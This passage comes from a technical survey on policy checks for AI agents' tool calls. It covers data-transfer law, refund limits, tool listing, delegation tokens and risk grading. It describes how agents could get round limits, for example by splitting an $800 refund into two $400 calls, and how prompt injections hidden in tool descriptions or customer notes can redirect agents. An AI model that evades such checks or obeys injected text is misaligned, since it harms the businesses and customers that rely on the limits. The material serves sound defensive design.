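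If the registry merely copies the provider's questionnaire answers into the credential, its signature proves that nobody has altered the answers since, not that they were true. The answers can also become outdated. Hou and colleagues describe tools that start out benign and turn malicious in a later update. They require a new identity check after significant changes, but someone has to notice the change. They illustrate the design with examples and don't measure how well a registry would catch false descriptions. The sample description also has no field for the place of processing, so a jurisdiction check would need one.

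Sharma and Shah (2026) observe in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an architecture proposal without test results, that one component of a system may represent trust as an identity claim, another as a list of approved vendors and a third as a score. They treat a minimum level of trust and the permitted place of processing as hard conditions. The system excludes any tool that fails either condition and compares the rest on cost, speed and reliability. This agrees with the intersection rule, but the company still has to define what counts as a pass.

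For the translation tool, a contract that names the operator and its subcontractors would be better evidence than a field in the tool's description, especially if an auditor has confirmed it. The company could store the evidence with the date of the last check and treat the trust domain as unknown once that date is too old.

### Four locations in one tool call

The translation call involves four countries.

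| Location | Country | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Philippines | The translated complaint goes to a contractor outside the EU |
| The person the data concern | France | EU law can protect her even against a company based elsewhere |
| The processing | Germany | The tool handles the text on servers inside the EU |
| The provider | United States | American authorities may be able to demand the text |

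If the tool's record has a single field, `region: EU`, that field describes only the servers in Germany. The tool passes the jurisdiction check, and the engine never evaluates the other three countries.

The location of the organisation responsible for the data matters too. EU data protection law covers the hotel chain's processing because the chain is established in France. It would also cover a complaint from a guest in Canada, so an engine that checked only the guest's address would fail to apply the law.

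Larsson separates several of these locations, though only for providers of AI models, not for tools in general. One field gives the region where data must stay, and another gives the country where the model must run. A third, `cloud_act_restricted`, refers to the CLOUD Act, an American law that, in Larsson's account, may compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data wherever it is stored. If this field is true, the system must refuse any provider that is registered or headquartered in the United States or has its main place of business there. Under the same rules, the translation tool would be refused because of its provider, even though its place of processing is acceptable.

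When two laws restrict a call, the engine can check each separately and require the call to pass both. Sharma and Shah apply this to calls between regions, which the policies of both regions must allow.

This method fails when one law requires what another forbids. An American court might order the translation company to hand over the complaint. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, such an order can be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, although the regulation's other grounds for a transfer may still apply. The company has the text by then, so no setting in the hotel chain's policy engine can resolve the conflict. The chain can only decide whether to accept this risk before it sends the complaint.

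Suppose the translation company won't disclose where it sends work when the Frankfurt servers are full. Larsson allows routing only to infrastructure confirmed to be in the required country. If no provider meets the conditions, the system must refer the request to whoever supervises the agent rather than fall back on a provider that fails them. Default deny has the same effect on a tool list, since it keeps the tool off the list until the provider discloses the location.

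### The GDPR's transfer rules as a policy check

Chapter V of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data leaving the EU. Article 44 allows a transfer to a third country only if the sender and the recipient comply with the chapter's conditions, which also apply to onward transfers from there to another third country. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* defines a third country as any country outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

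The GDPR doesn't define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out three criteria in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The National Law Review notes that an operation has to meet all three. The sender must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, it must make the data available to another organisation, and that organisation must be in a third country.

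A policy engine could apply the rules in this order:

1. **Does the call contain personal data?** This means any information about an identified or identifiable person. If there is none, Chapter V doesn't apply and the tool passes this check.
2. **Is the sender subject to the GDPR for this processing?** It can be subject to the law even without an office in the EU, for instance if it offers services to people there. If not, the tool passes.
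3. **Does the call make the data available to another organisation in a third country?** If not, there is no transfer and the tool passes.
4. **Does an adequacy decision cover the recipient?** In such a decision, the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately. If one applies, the tool passes.
5. **Has the sender put appropriate safeguards in place?** These include standard contractual clauses and binding rules within a group of companies. People must also have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. If the safeguards are sufficient, the tool passes.
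6. **Does an exception for a specific situation apply?** One example is the explicit consent of a person who knows the risks. The engine should refer this question to a human, because the exceptions are narrow and depend on the case.
7. **Otherwise, the tool fails.** If the recipient passes the data on, the engine repeats the check for the next recipient.

Steps 4 to 6 correspond to Articles 45, 46 and 49, and the Data Protection Commission also starts with adequacy.

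For the translation tool, the result depends on which company the hotel chain has a contract with, even if the tool, servers and text are the same. If the chain has hired the American company directly, the recipient is in a third country even though its servers are in Frankfurt, and the check continues at step 4. If it has hired an Irish subsidiary that keeps the text inside the EEA, there appears to be no transfer at step 3.

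The user's location needs a separate check. The contractor in the Philippines is a separate organisation, so showing its employee the complaint is a transfer whichever translation tool the agent uses. If an employee of the hotel chain opened the complaint on a business trip to Manila, no other organisation would receive it, so the third criterion would not be met. An engine given only the user's country could not distinguish these cases.

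A call that passes the transfer check can still be unlawful. Article 44 applies alongside the rest of the regulation, which has stricter rules for health data such as the guest's allergic reaction. Some duties also remain when there is no transfer. The traveller to Manila, for example, still has to keep the complaint secure. According to JD Supra, the EDPB's guidelines also describe safeguards for EU data processed outside the EEA in such cases.

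### What an "EU only" field leaves out

Many of these questions disappear if a company simply requires all processing to stay in the EU. The cost of this rule is easier to see in symbols. Let $R(t,q)$ be all the organisations that receive personal data when tool $t$ handles request $q$, including subcontractors. The transfer check passes if

$$\forall r \in R(t,q): \; n(r,q) \lor a(r,q) \lor s(r,q) \lor d(r,q),$$

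where $n$ means that no transfer to a third country takes place, $a$ that an adequacy decision applies, $s$ that sufficient safeguards are in place, and $d$ that an exception applies. An "EU only" rule drops the last three options and accepts a recipient only if the data stay in the EU. It therefore refuses some tools that the law would allow, such as one in a country with an adequacy decision. Taken literally, it also refuses a tool in Norway, which the GDPR treats in the same way as one in Germany.

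A yes-or-no field on the tool can't represent these options, because some depend on the organisations or people involved in the transfer. Standard contractual clauses bind two particular organisations, so a tool may be available to one customer and not to another. Consent comes from a particular person for a proposed transfer, so the same tool can pass for a complaint from a guest who has consented and fail for one from a guest who hasn't. An adequacy decision may cover only part of a country or certain sectors, and the Commission can repeal it. A more accurate record would name the recipient, its country, the legal basis for the transfer, the data it covers and the date of the next review.

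Some companies set even narrower limits, such as "Germany only", which the GDPR's transfer rules don't require. *International transfers*, a page by the Czech data protection authority (ÚOOÚ), explains that personal data can move freely within the EU and EEA, and that data protection alone cannot justify restrictions between member states. A company with such a rule presumably has another reason, such as a promise to a customer.

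"EU only" can still be a sensible policy. The company doesn't have to evaluate foreign law or track adequacy decisions, and the engine can test the rule quickly once somebody has verified the locations. But the company should record the rule as its own choice rather than a legal requirement. Otherwise, an administrator who needs a tool in a third country may assume the law forbids it when a contract would have been enough.

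### Risk classes and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sorts AI by risk, but its categories apply to AI systems and their uses, whereas a risk class applies to a single tool. The Act prohibits some uses and imposes detailed duties on others that it classes as high-risk.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives an example from lending. Annex III of the EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

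Suppose a bank gives a medium risk class to a tool that retrieves a person's credit report, because the tool only reads data. An agent that uses the report to decide on a loan falls into the high-risk category, while one that uses it only to detect fraud falls under the exception, even though the tool's risk class is the same. The bank may well give a payment tool a high risk class because a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse, but an agent that uses it to pay the bank's stationery supplier isn't evaluating anyone's creditworthiness.

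The policy engine therefore needs a separate field for the legal category of the use. If an administrator copied "high-risk" from the Act into the risk class of every tool that a lending agent uses, a harmless calculator would need the same approval as a payment. If the administrator instead inferred the legal category from the tools, an agent that only read data could be wrongly exempted from the Act's duties on human oversight and logging.

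Similar labels in other work add to the confusion, but they can't replace the Act's categories because each grades a different object by its own criteria. Hou and colleagues give each task or call a risk level from low to critical, and each tool a separate sensitivity level. Larsson assigns a risk level to a whole agent and requires human oversight if that level is high.

Guda and colleagues go further and argue that giving an agent access to tools beyond its instructions for use breaches the Act, even if nobody has misused them. The provision they cite requires organisations that deploy a high-risk system to take measures to ensure that they *use* it according to those instructions. Access to unnecessary tools may be evidence that the measures are too weak, but the wording doesn't clearly make access itself a breach.

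### Where the model processes the prompt

Hiding a tool from an agent controls only what that tool receives. Suppose the hotel chain takes the American translation tool off the list. The agent still has to read the complaint, so its host software puts the text into the model's context and sends it to wherever the model runs. If the model runs in a data centre in the United States, the complaint goes there even though every tool on the list is European. The same happens to any personal data that a permitted tool returns.

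The company therefore has to treat the model's provider as another recipient and run the jurisdiction check on it before sending the first prompt. In Larsson's draft, the routing software first confirms that the provider is on the agent's approved list. It then tests for US jurisdiction where the agent's settings require it, confirms that the provider has infrastructure in the specified country, and requires a contractual guarantee that prompts and outputs stay in the specified region. The software must log each decision and must not switch to a provider that fails these tests, even if the preferred model is unavailable.

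Larsson's own example shows how easily such settings can go wrong. The agent in it must avoid providers under US jurisdiction, but its approved providers are European endpoints of Anthropic and Amazon, both American companies. Under his rules, the router would have to refuse both and refer every request to the agent's supervisor. The example also marks the model as not subject to foreign intelligence law, although it gives the provider's jurisdiction as the United States and the draft lists American intelligence laws as a concern. A company could catch such contradictions by testing each new set of declarations against its own rules before using it.

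### A redaction proxy in regulated finance

Guda and colleagues faced the problem of the model's location when they deployed agents for a consumer credit product in the United States, where the law requires lenders to verify their customers' identities. One agent coordinated four others, which checked identity documents, retrieved credit bureau data, determined which payment policies applied and decided whether a customer needed further verification.

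The older system, which combined fixed rules with human review, had kept customer data in fewer components. The agents added two points where data could leave the permitted environment. One was the retrieval store, a database the agents fetched documents from. The other was the model's endpoint, which Guda and colleagues considered the hardest to control because an outside company often runs it, possibly in another country.

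They decided not to send customer documents to the model. Software inside the permitted environment extracted only the fields that the identity check required. A redaction proxy then removed personal details or replaced them with tokens, meaningless substitutes for names and other identifiers. The model worked with these tokens, while the table linking them to real people stayed inside the permitted environment. Extracting only the required fields also reduced the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker could no longer reach the model through the full text of a document, though a malicious value in an extracted field could still get through.

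Because this protection limited the model to the extracted fields, a person had to decide any case that depended on other information. Such cases were part of the roughly one in five that went to human review. The rest finished the same day, compared with a median of two to three days before. Guda and colleagues changed the whole process at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the proxy.

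The paper makes a strong claim when it describes the proxy's output as "no longer personal data". The GDPR treats data as pseudonymised, not anonymous, if someone can still link them to a person using separately stored information, and the lender holds a table that allows this. Even without the table, a combination of income, employer and postcode might identify someone. A company that relied on this claim to skip the transfer check would need to show that the model's provider couldn't identify the customers. The deployment didn't test the claim, because it operated under American law and the discussion of EU law is the paper's own analysis.

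Their formal model lists data residency among the threats that its rules prevent, but this guarantee covers only the step at which data reach the AI model. It holds only if the extraction software and the proxy run in the right country. If they ran elsewhere, the original documents would cross the border before any names were removed. The software must also recognise every personal detail.

Guda and colleagues describe problems that arose in real use at a single lender and a solution that the lender was able to run. But the lender's records are confidential, and the public code is a separate implementation that uses synthetic data. Guda and colleagues also don't report how often the proxy missed a personal detail or whether any data crossed the boundary. Their account therefore can't establish how well the method works or how it would perform at another company.

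One failure they report matters for any check that depends on the law. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for customers above a certain credit score. The new policy reached the agents' document system, but a reviewer had not yet approved it, so the agents kept applying the old one. The agents' monitoring didn't detect this, but an internal audit found that customers had gone through checks they no longer needed.

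In that case, the delay made the system too strict. But if the European Commission repealed an adequacy decision and the new rule also had to wait for approval, agents would keep sending data to a country that no longer qualified. Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to a human as soon as a newer policy arrives, even before anyone approves it. The public code includes a scenario for this remedy, but they report no results from using it at the lender.

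## Deployed systems: where in the workflow the checks run

Suppose an online shop gives its support agent a tool called `process_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount and a reason. Support staff can issue refunds of less than $500 through the agent, the limit used in one of AWS's sample policies. The shop first registers the tool with its gateway, the gateway lists it, and the planner decides to use it. The agent then calls the tool, or delegates the refund to another agent, and receives the result.

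A policy check can run at each of these six stages, but it can only use the facts available by then.

| Stage | New information | Possible check | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The tool's description, input format and operator | Scan the description and test the rules against the input format | A rule limits `ammount`, a field the tool doesn't have |
| Listing | The user and the agent | Hide the tool from anyone who can never make a refund | A warehouse worker's agent reads a description it has no use for, including any instructions hidden in it |
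| Planning | The steps the agent intends to take | Compare the whole plan with the task and the agent's authority | Two refunds of $400 replace one of $800 |
| Call | The order and the amount | Refuse refunds of $500 or more | A refund of $800 goes through |
| Delegation | The second agent and the authority it receives | Limit the second agent to what the first one may do | A finance agent refunds $5,000 with its own, broader credential |
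| Result | The tool's output | Remove card numbers and injected instructions | A customer's note on the order changes the agent's next step |

### Testing the rules at registration

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a policy service that attaches a policy engine to a gateway between the agents and their tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service in March. Administrators can write rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language, which the service converts to Cedar. Someone should check the converted rule, because it can differ from the description. For example, "up to $500" includes a refund of exactly $500, but AWS's sample rule excludes it.

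The engine keeps a schema of the gateway's tools and their parameters, and AWS validates policies against it. This should catch a rule that misspells a parameter as `ammount`, the same kind of mistake as `pwner` in the Cedar example. Administrators can apparently override the result, since a sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* creates a policy with the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`.

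Rules that are valid individually can also conflict with each other. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents an authorisation layer for agents' tool calls, with an analyser that examines a whole policy before anyone uses it. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, the analyser checked all 28 pairs and found that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule prevented it from holding both. Without the analyser, the operator would probably have discovered the conflict when a legitimate deletion failed.

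### Why AgentCore lists tools it may later refuse

When the gateway puts together the tool list, it knows who is asking but not what amount the agent will enter. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains how the listing check deals with this. AgentCore lists a tool if there is any set of circumstances in which the policy would permit the caller to use it. Let $\text{permit}(u,t,x)$ be 1 if user $u$ may call tool $t$ in circumstances $x$, which include the arguments. The list for $u$ is then

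$$L(u) = \{\, t \in T : \exists x \;\; \text{permit}(u,t,x) = 1 \,\}.$$

The call check evaluates $\text{permit}(u,t,x_0)$ for the actual circumstances $x_0$.

A support worker may issue a $450 refund, so `process_refund` is on the list of tools for that worker's agent. If the agent then requests an $800 refund, the call check blocks it. A warehouse worker may not issue refunds of any amount, so the tool is not on the list for that worker's agent.

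A stricter check could list a tool only if the policy permits every possible call to it. That would hide `process_refund` from everyone, because some refunds exceed the limit, so support staff could no longer make even small refunds. AgentCore's rule avoids this, but the list is then safe only if each call is also checked. Read literally, the rule would also list a tool at midnight even if the policy permits it only during office hours.

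The planner may not learn why the gateway refused a call. AWS's sample refusal says the gateway denied the request by default because no policy applied to it, but doesn't mention the $500 limit. An agent given this message might give up, try a smaller amount or look for another tool. If the shop includes the limit in the tool's description, the planner can refer larger refunds to a person from the start.

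### Planning and the seven mediation points

An agent that isn't allowed to refund $800 could make two refunds of $400. Each call passes the check on its own, so the shop can catch this only by looking at the agent's plan or its earlier calls.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a system in which one component makes policy decisions and four others enforce them, in the network, identity systems, the machines that run the agent, and data stores. The deciding component can intervene at seven points, which Tallam calls mediation points. For the refund, they work as follows:

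1. **Plan formation.** The agent intends to look up the order, refund the customer and send a confirmation. A check can evaluate these steps together.
2. **Context retrieval.** Before the agent reads any order, a check can restrict which records it may consult.
3. **Tool selection.** The agent chooses `process_refund`, and a check establishes whether this user and agent may use the tool at this step.
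4. **Argument generation.** The agent enters $800, which a check can compare with the limit.
5. **Action commit.** The call is about to leave the system. This is the last point at which a check can stop the refund without anyone having to reverse it.
6. **Output return.** A check examines the tool's response before the agent uses it in its next plan.
7. **Audit emission.** A check confirms that the decision record is complete before the system seals it.

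Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful point for a check, because the most information is available there and intervening causes the least disruption. But most current agent software gives a policy engine little access to the plan, and some agents never write one down. Existing systems mostly intervene at action commit, where the tool's interface provides a natural boundary but the engine has less information about the agent's goal.

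A system built on this scheme would still need a listing check to keep malicious tool descriptions away from the planner, because none of the seven points specifically covers the moment when the host software puts the tool list into the model's context.

Tallam also wants a policy engine to do more than allow or refuse calls. It could pause the agent, escalate the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier steps. For the $800 refund, the obvious choice is to escalate to a manager. Modifying the call would be a poor choice, because in Tallam's design the agent continues as if it had proposed the modified call itself. That works when the engine replaces a raw account number with a token, but if the engine reduced $800 to $499, the customer would get the wrong amount and the agent would have no reason to correct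 it.

The architecture remains largely untested. Tallam built the core of the policy engine and confirmed that it handled delegated permissions and decision records correctly in every trial, but didn't test the full system with live agents. The arguments that the design is correct are informal, not proofs.

Some deployed systems can already apply rules to a series of calls. AgentCore supports temporal policies, which take earlier calls in a session into account, so a shop might use one to catch the second $400 refund. The gateway tracks each session by an identifier that the client must generate and send with every request. If the engine has a temporal policy, requests without the identifier fail. But a client that sends a new identifier presumably starts a new session without the earlier refund in its history, so the shop's host software should generate the identifier instead of the model.

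### Delegation and the returned result

AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, checks each call in two stages. First, the agent proposes a call and declares its purpose, and the policy engine tests seven conditions, including whether the policy allows this purpose for the tool and whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps. If all seven hold, the engine issues a signed token, which a gateway verifies immediately before forwarding the call.

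In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must first obtain permission to read the account balance. The engine also checks where the recipient's name came from. It accepts a name from the user's request but rejects one that appears only in untrusted text, such as the description of an earlier transaction. The model declares the purpose itself, so the purpose check only stops an agent from using a token for a different declared purpose.

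An agent can delegate its authority to a second agent through a new token, which covers the same action on the same resource and cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original. Each delegation also reduces the number of further delegations allowed. When the last agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the policy engine and checks whether any of them has been revoked. With a delegated token, the finance agent in the table couldn't do anything the support agent wasn't allowed to do. The design doesn't yet cover agents under separate administrations, which would need a token exchange between their domains.

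Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the material agents read during office, travel and banking tasks. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero over 949 attacked runs. Agents completed the user's original task in 75.0% of these runs, compared with 75.7% without AgentCap, but on tasks without an attack, completion fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, down from 45.6%. Some of the successful attacks only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy did not protect.

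These figures come from a single run of each test, with policies that suited the tests unusually well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tool formats and its descriptions of the users' tasks, then left them unchanged during the evaluation. A shop can't know its customers' future requests in such detail, so its policies would probably block more legitimate calls or let more attacks through.

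Even a correct call can return a harmful result. The order might contain a note from the customer with instructions for the agent, or more personal data than the refund requires. In Millstone and colleagues' experiment, much of the protection came from removing such data before it reached the model. A check at this stage can keep the text from the planner, but it can't undo the refund.

### AgentCore, agentgateway and the Agent Governance Toolkit

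Three available products run their checks at different stages. agentgateway is a gateway for agents' traffic, including calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a public preview as of April 2026, is open-source software that sits between an MCP client and the servers that run its tools.

| | AgentCore | agentgateway | Agent Governance Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
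| What it removes from the list | Tools the caller could never use | Tools and other resources that the rules don't allow the caller | Tools whose definitions show signs of an attack |
| Check on each call | Yes, including the arguments | Yes, but checking the arguments takes a separate policy | Yes |
| No rule applies | Refuses the call | Examples imply refusal | Not specified |
| Policy engine unavailable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

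AgentCore's policies apply only to tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts (prepared instructions) and resources (files and other data), which the gateway always lets through. If a server offers the shop's customer file as a resource, a rule that hides the customer lookup tool won't protect the file. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* describes rules that can refer to prompts and resources as well as tools.

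With agentgateway, the shop would have to split its refund policy in two. The rules that filter the tool list also run on each call, but they can't read the call's arguments. One of these rules would let support staff call `process_refund`, and a separate policy on the network route would enforce the $500 limit. If an administrator wrote only the first rule, the tool list would be correct but refunds would have no limit.

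agentgateway can also combine the tools of several servers in one list, with different rules for each server. It applies these rules after the servers have responded. In the documentation's example, the gateway still connects to a server for administrators and requests its tools on behalf of a user who isn't one, then removes them from the list. The user doesn't see the tools, but the server receives a connection. If the server belongs to an organisation the shop doesn't trust, the shop should add a condition that excludes the whole server.

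Microsoft's toolkit scans tool definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of other tools. Such a scan can block a malicious description, but it wouldn't hide a legitimate refund tool from the warehouse worker. The toolkit applies its written rules later, to each call, and also inspects the responses. It evaluates calls one at a time, so it would miss the two refunds of $400. Microsoft plans to add checks on sequences of calls.

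AgentCore refuses a call if no policy applies. agentgateway's examples imply the same, because a single rule that allows one user to call a tool excludes everyone else. None of the three documents specifies what happens if the policy engine stops responding. A company that uses one of the products can find out by switching off the engine in a trial environment and sending a call that the policy would refuse. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every component responsible for enforcing the decision confirms that it has done so.

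These documents show how the products are supposed to work, but not how well they resist attacks. For example, agentgateway reports that automated tests ran every step of its instructions successfully, which shows that the configuration works as described. Microsoft reports a red-team test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, in which agents given only written safety instructions violated policy 26.67% of the time. This result supports external checks in general, but it doesn't measure how many violations Microsoft's toolkit would have prevented.

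### Log-only trials

A new rule can easily block legitimate work, so AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends testing rules on live traffic before enforcing them. In AgentCore's log-only mode, the engine evaluates the rule on each request and records the result without letting it affect the decision. It also determines whether the rule would have changed the decision. If the number of decisions the rule would have changed stays at zero, AWS concludes that enforcing it won't block current traffic.

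Administrators can put either a single policy or the whole engine in log-only mode. If they choose the engine, the gateway enforces none of its policies, including those marked as active. An administrator who wants to test one new rule but puts the whole engine in log-only mode by mistake would therefore stop the gateway from enforcing the existing $500 limit.

The engine tests each log-only policy together with the active policies but not with other log-only policies. Suppose the shop tries out two new rules, one that permits managers to refund less than $2,000 and another that forbids any refund above $1,000. A manager's agent requests a $1,500 refund, which the current rules refuse. Tested without the forbid rule, the new permit rule would allow the refund, so the engine counts a changed decision. If the shop later enforced both rules, the forbid rule would block the refund and the counted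 change would not occur.

A trial also covers only the requests that arrive during it. Two quiet weeks may not include any fraud or any of the unusual refunds the shop makes after Christmas. Because the calls go through, the trial doesn't show how the agent would react to a refusal. It might repeat the call or try another tool. Harmful calls go through too, so a shop with an urgent problem may prefer to enforce a strict rule immediately, even if that blocks some legitimate work.

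### When a user loses a role during a session

Suppose a support worker's agent loads its tool list at 10:00, and at 10:02 the worker moves to another department and loses the support role. If the list is cached for five minutes, it still includes `process_refund` at 10:04, and the planner may call that tool. The call check should block the call, because it runs again for every call.

The check at call time catches a change of role only if it has the user's current role. AgentCore's rules can read the role from the access token that comes with the request. If the identity system issued a one-hour token at 10:00, the token still contains the support role at 10:04, even if the user has since lost that role. The listing check and the call-time check both pass, and the log shows an authorised refund by a member of the support staff. Refreshing the tool list more often wouldn't help, because the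 listing check reads the same token.

The shop can shorten the lifetime of its tokens or check at each call whether anyone has revoked them. AgentCap does both. In an emergency, an AgentCore administrator could add a rule that forbids refunds by this worker. The rule would apply even while the old token remained valid, and AWS says policy changes take effect within a few seconds.

A stale list can also omit tools that the worker is now allowed to use. If a worker gains the support role at 10:02, the agent may say for a few minutes that it can't make refunds. This is inconvenient but doesn't give anyone access they shouldn't have.

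### How much delay the checks add

Running a policy check on every call takes little computing time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured AgentCap's operations over 10,000 iterations and report these medians:

| Operation | Median time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Issuing a token | 66.9 |
| Verifying a token | 79.9 |
| A chain of three delegations | 151.4 |
| Checking for forbidden combinations of permissions | 0.6 |
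| Updating the agent's trust score | 1.0 |

Issuing and verifying a token takes roughly 147 microseconds in total. The paper doesn't report the hardware or any network delay, which could easily exceed this if the policy engine runs on another machine. Tallam reports less than ten microseconds for a decision by the core engine. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond per call for typical rules in its own tests.

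Tripathi and colleagues' eight-condition engine took a median of 71 milliseconds, nearly 500 times as long as AgentCap's two steps. The measurements come from different systems and may not include the same work, so they don't show which engine is faster. A company should measure the total time from when the agent proposes a call to when the call starts. Even 71 milliseconds matters little for an agent that waits several seconds for a model's response before each call.

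### Does changing the tool list waste computation?

A common objection to listing checks is that changing the tool list during a conversation costs money and confuses the model. Model providers offer prompt caching, which stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt so the next request can reuse it, as long as the beginning stays exactly the same. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, the tool definitions come first, followed by the system instructions and the messages. Removing `process_refund` from the definitions therefore invalidates the cache for the entire conversation.

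Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and reading from the cache costs a tenth of that. Writing to the cache costs 25% more than the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*. A conversation of 100,000 tokens costs about 5 cents to read from the cache, but about 63 cents to process and cache again after the tool list changes. On Claude Fable 5.1, which has a higher input price but cheaper cache reads, the same change raises the cost from 2.5 cents to $1.25. The shop pays this once per change, since later requests can use the new cache.

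On Claude Fable 5.1, changing the tool list can also interrupt the agent. The API checks whether anything before the model's earlier reasoning has changed, including the tool definitions. If so, it rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, discards the affected reasoning. Anthropic uses the check to prevent attackers from reusing reasoning that the model produced under different instructions. The check applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and Anthropic plans to enforce it for all users on later models.

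The objection is therefore correct about changes during a conversation, at least for Anthropic's models, but it doesn't apply to a list that the policy engine shortens before the conversation begins. The user's role, the tool's operator and the place of processing are usually known by then, so the warehouse worker's agent can start without `process_refund` and keep the same list throughout. The shop may lose some savings between conversations, because agents with different lists can't share cached text that comes after the tool definitions.

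When access changes during a conversation, the host software can keep the tool definitions unchanged and restrict which tools the model may use. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a way to do this, in beta since July 2026. The host software declares all the tools at the start. When the worker loses the support role, the host software adds a message to the conversation that withdraws `process_refund` from that point on. The earlier text doesn't change, so the cache remains valid.

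With this method, unlike a listing check, the model has already read the description of the withdrawn tool. The host software can avoid this by declaring a tool as deferred, which keeps its definition out of the model's context until a later message adds it. The shop could defer `process_refund` and add it only after the policy engine has confirmed the user's role.

Withdrawal also can't take effect between a tool call and its result, because the API rejects a withdrawal message placed there. The host software has to wait for the result. If the agent has already proposed a refund when the worker loses the role, only a call check can stop the refund. The gateway should also refuse later calls to the withdrawn tool.

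Other ways of restricting a fixed tool list also have limits. Anthropic's `tool_choice` setting controls whether the model must use a tool, and changing it invalidates cached messages but not cached tool definitions. On Claude Fable 5.1, developers can use it to turn off all tools or let the model choose, but can no longer use it to force a particular tool. In *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that changing the equivalent setting lost the whole cached beginning of the prompt. According to a reply in *Different configTool on every API request* on Google's forum, a request that uses stored content can't have its own tool settings. These posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and either company may since have changed its software.

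Anthropic's documentation contains less evidence on whether changing the tool list confuses the model. Anthropic recommends telling the model what has changed, for instance that it can't delete branches for the rest of the session, but doesn't report how often models make mistakes with or without such a message. A long fixed list may also cause mistakes. AWS warns that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to choose the wrong one.

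## Controlled experiments: withholding high-risk tools until they are authorised

The risk check in the HR example worked because the company had already given every tool a risk class. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a way to assign these classes and a listing check that uses them at every step of a task. The method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), keeps a high-risk tool off the list until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised it.

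### Grading tools by their effects

Iyer and Babu grade a tool by whether its effects are reversible, whether outsiders can see them and whether it transfers value. The grade depends on what the tool does, not on its name.

| Risk class | What the tool does | Example | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads data or changes only the agent's own working notes | `search_emails` | The mailbox stays as it was |
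| Medium | Changes the user's data reversibly or within narrow limits | `move_file` | The user can move the file back |
| High | Does something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of value | `transfer_funds` | The money leaves the account |

Visibility to outsiders needs its own criterion because other people may act on what they see. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has already acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that books a trip over budget and can cancel the hotel but not the non-refundable flight. If one tool books both, its risk grade has to be based on the flight booking.

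When a tool falls between two grades, it gets the higher one. Two people independently graded the 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's benchmark. They disagreed on cases such as saving a draft (low or medium) and updating a calendar event, which could be high-risk if it moves a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu don't report how often the two graders disagreed. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge whether tools on public servers were destructive, and the models agreed on 89% of them. Human annotators disagreed with the resulting labels on 5 of the 56 tools they were sure about, each time because they considered the action reversible or harmless.

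Iyer and Babu argue that too high a grade merely adds an authorisation step, while too low a grade can expose a dangerous tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) also takes a cautious approach, treating a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. But this caution can produce so many prompts that people may stop reading them. Yao and colleagues paired 25 open-source applications with a sample of tools and calculated how often users would see a prompt if every application asked before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. For harmless tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairings with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

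Other scales use different criteria. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* also considers the account permissions that a tool requires. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts bulk exports in the high-risk class. This matters for `export_records` in the HR example, which may copy the whole staff database but could count as low-risk under Iyer and Babu's criteria if it only reads records into the agent's working notes.

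### Grading servers automatically

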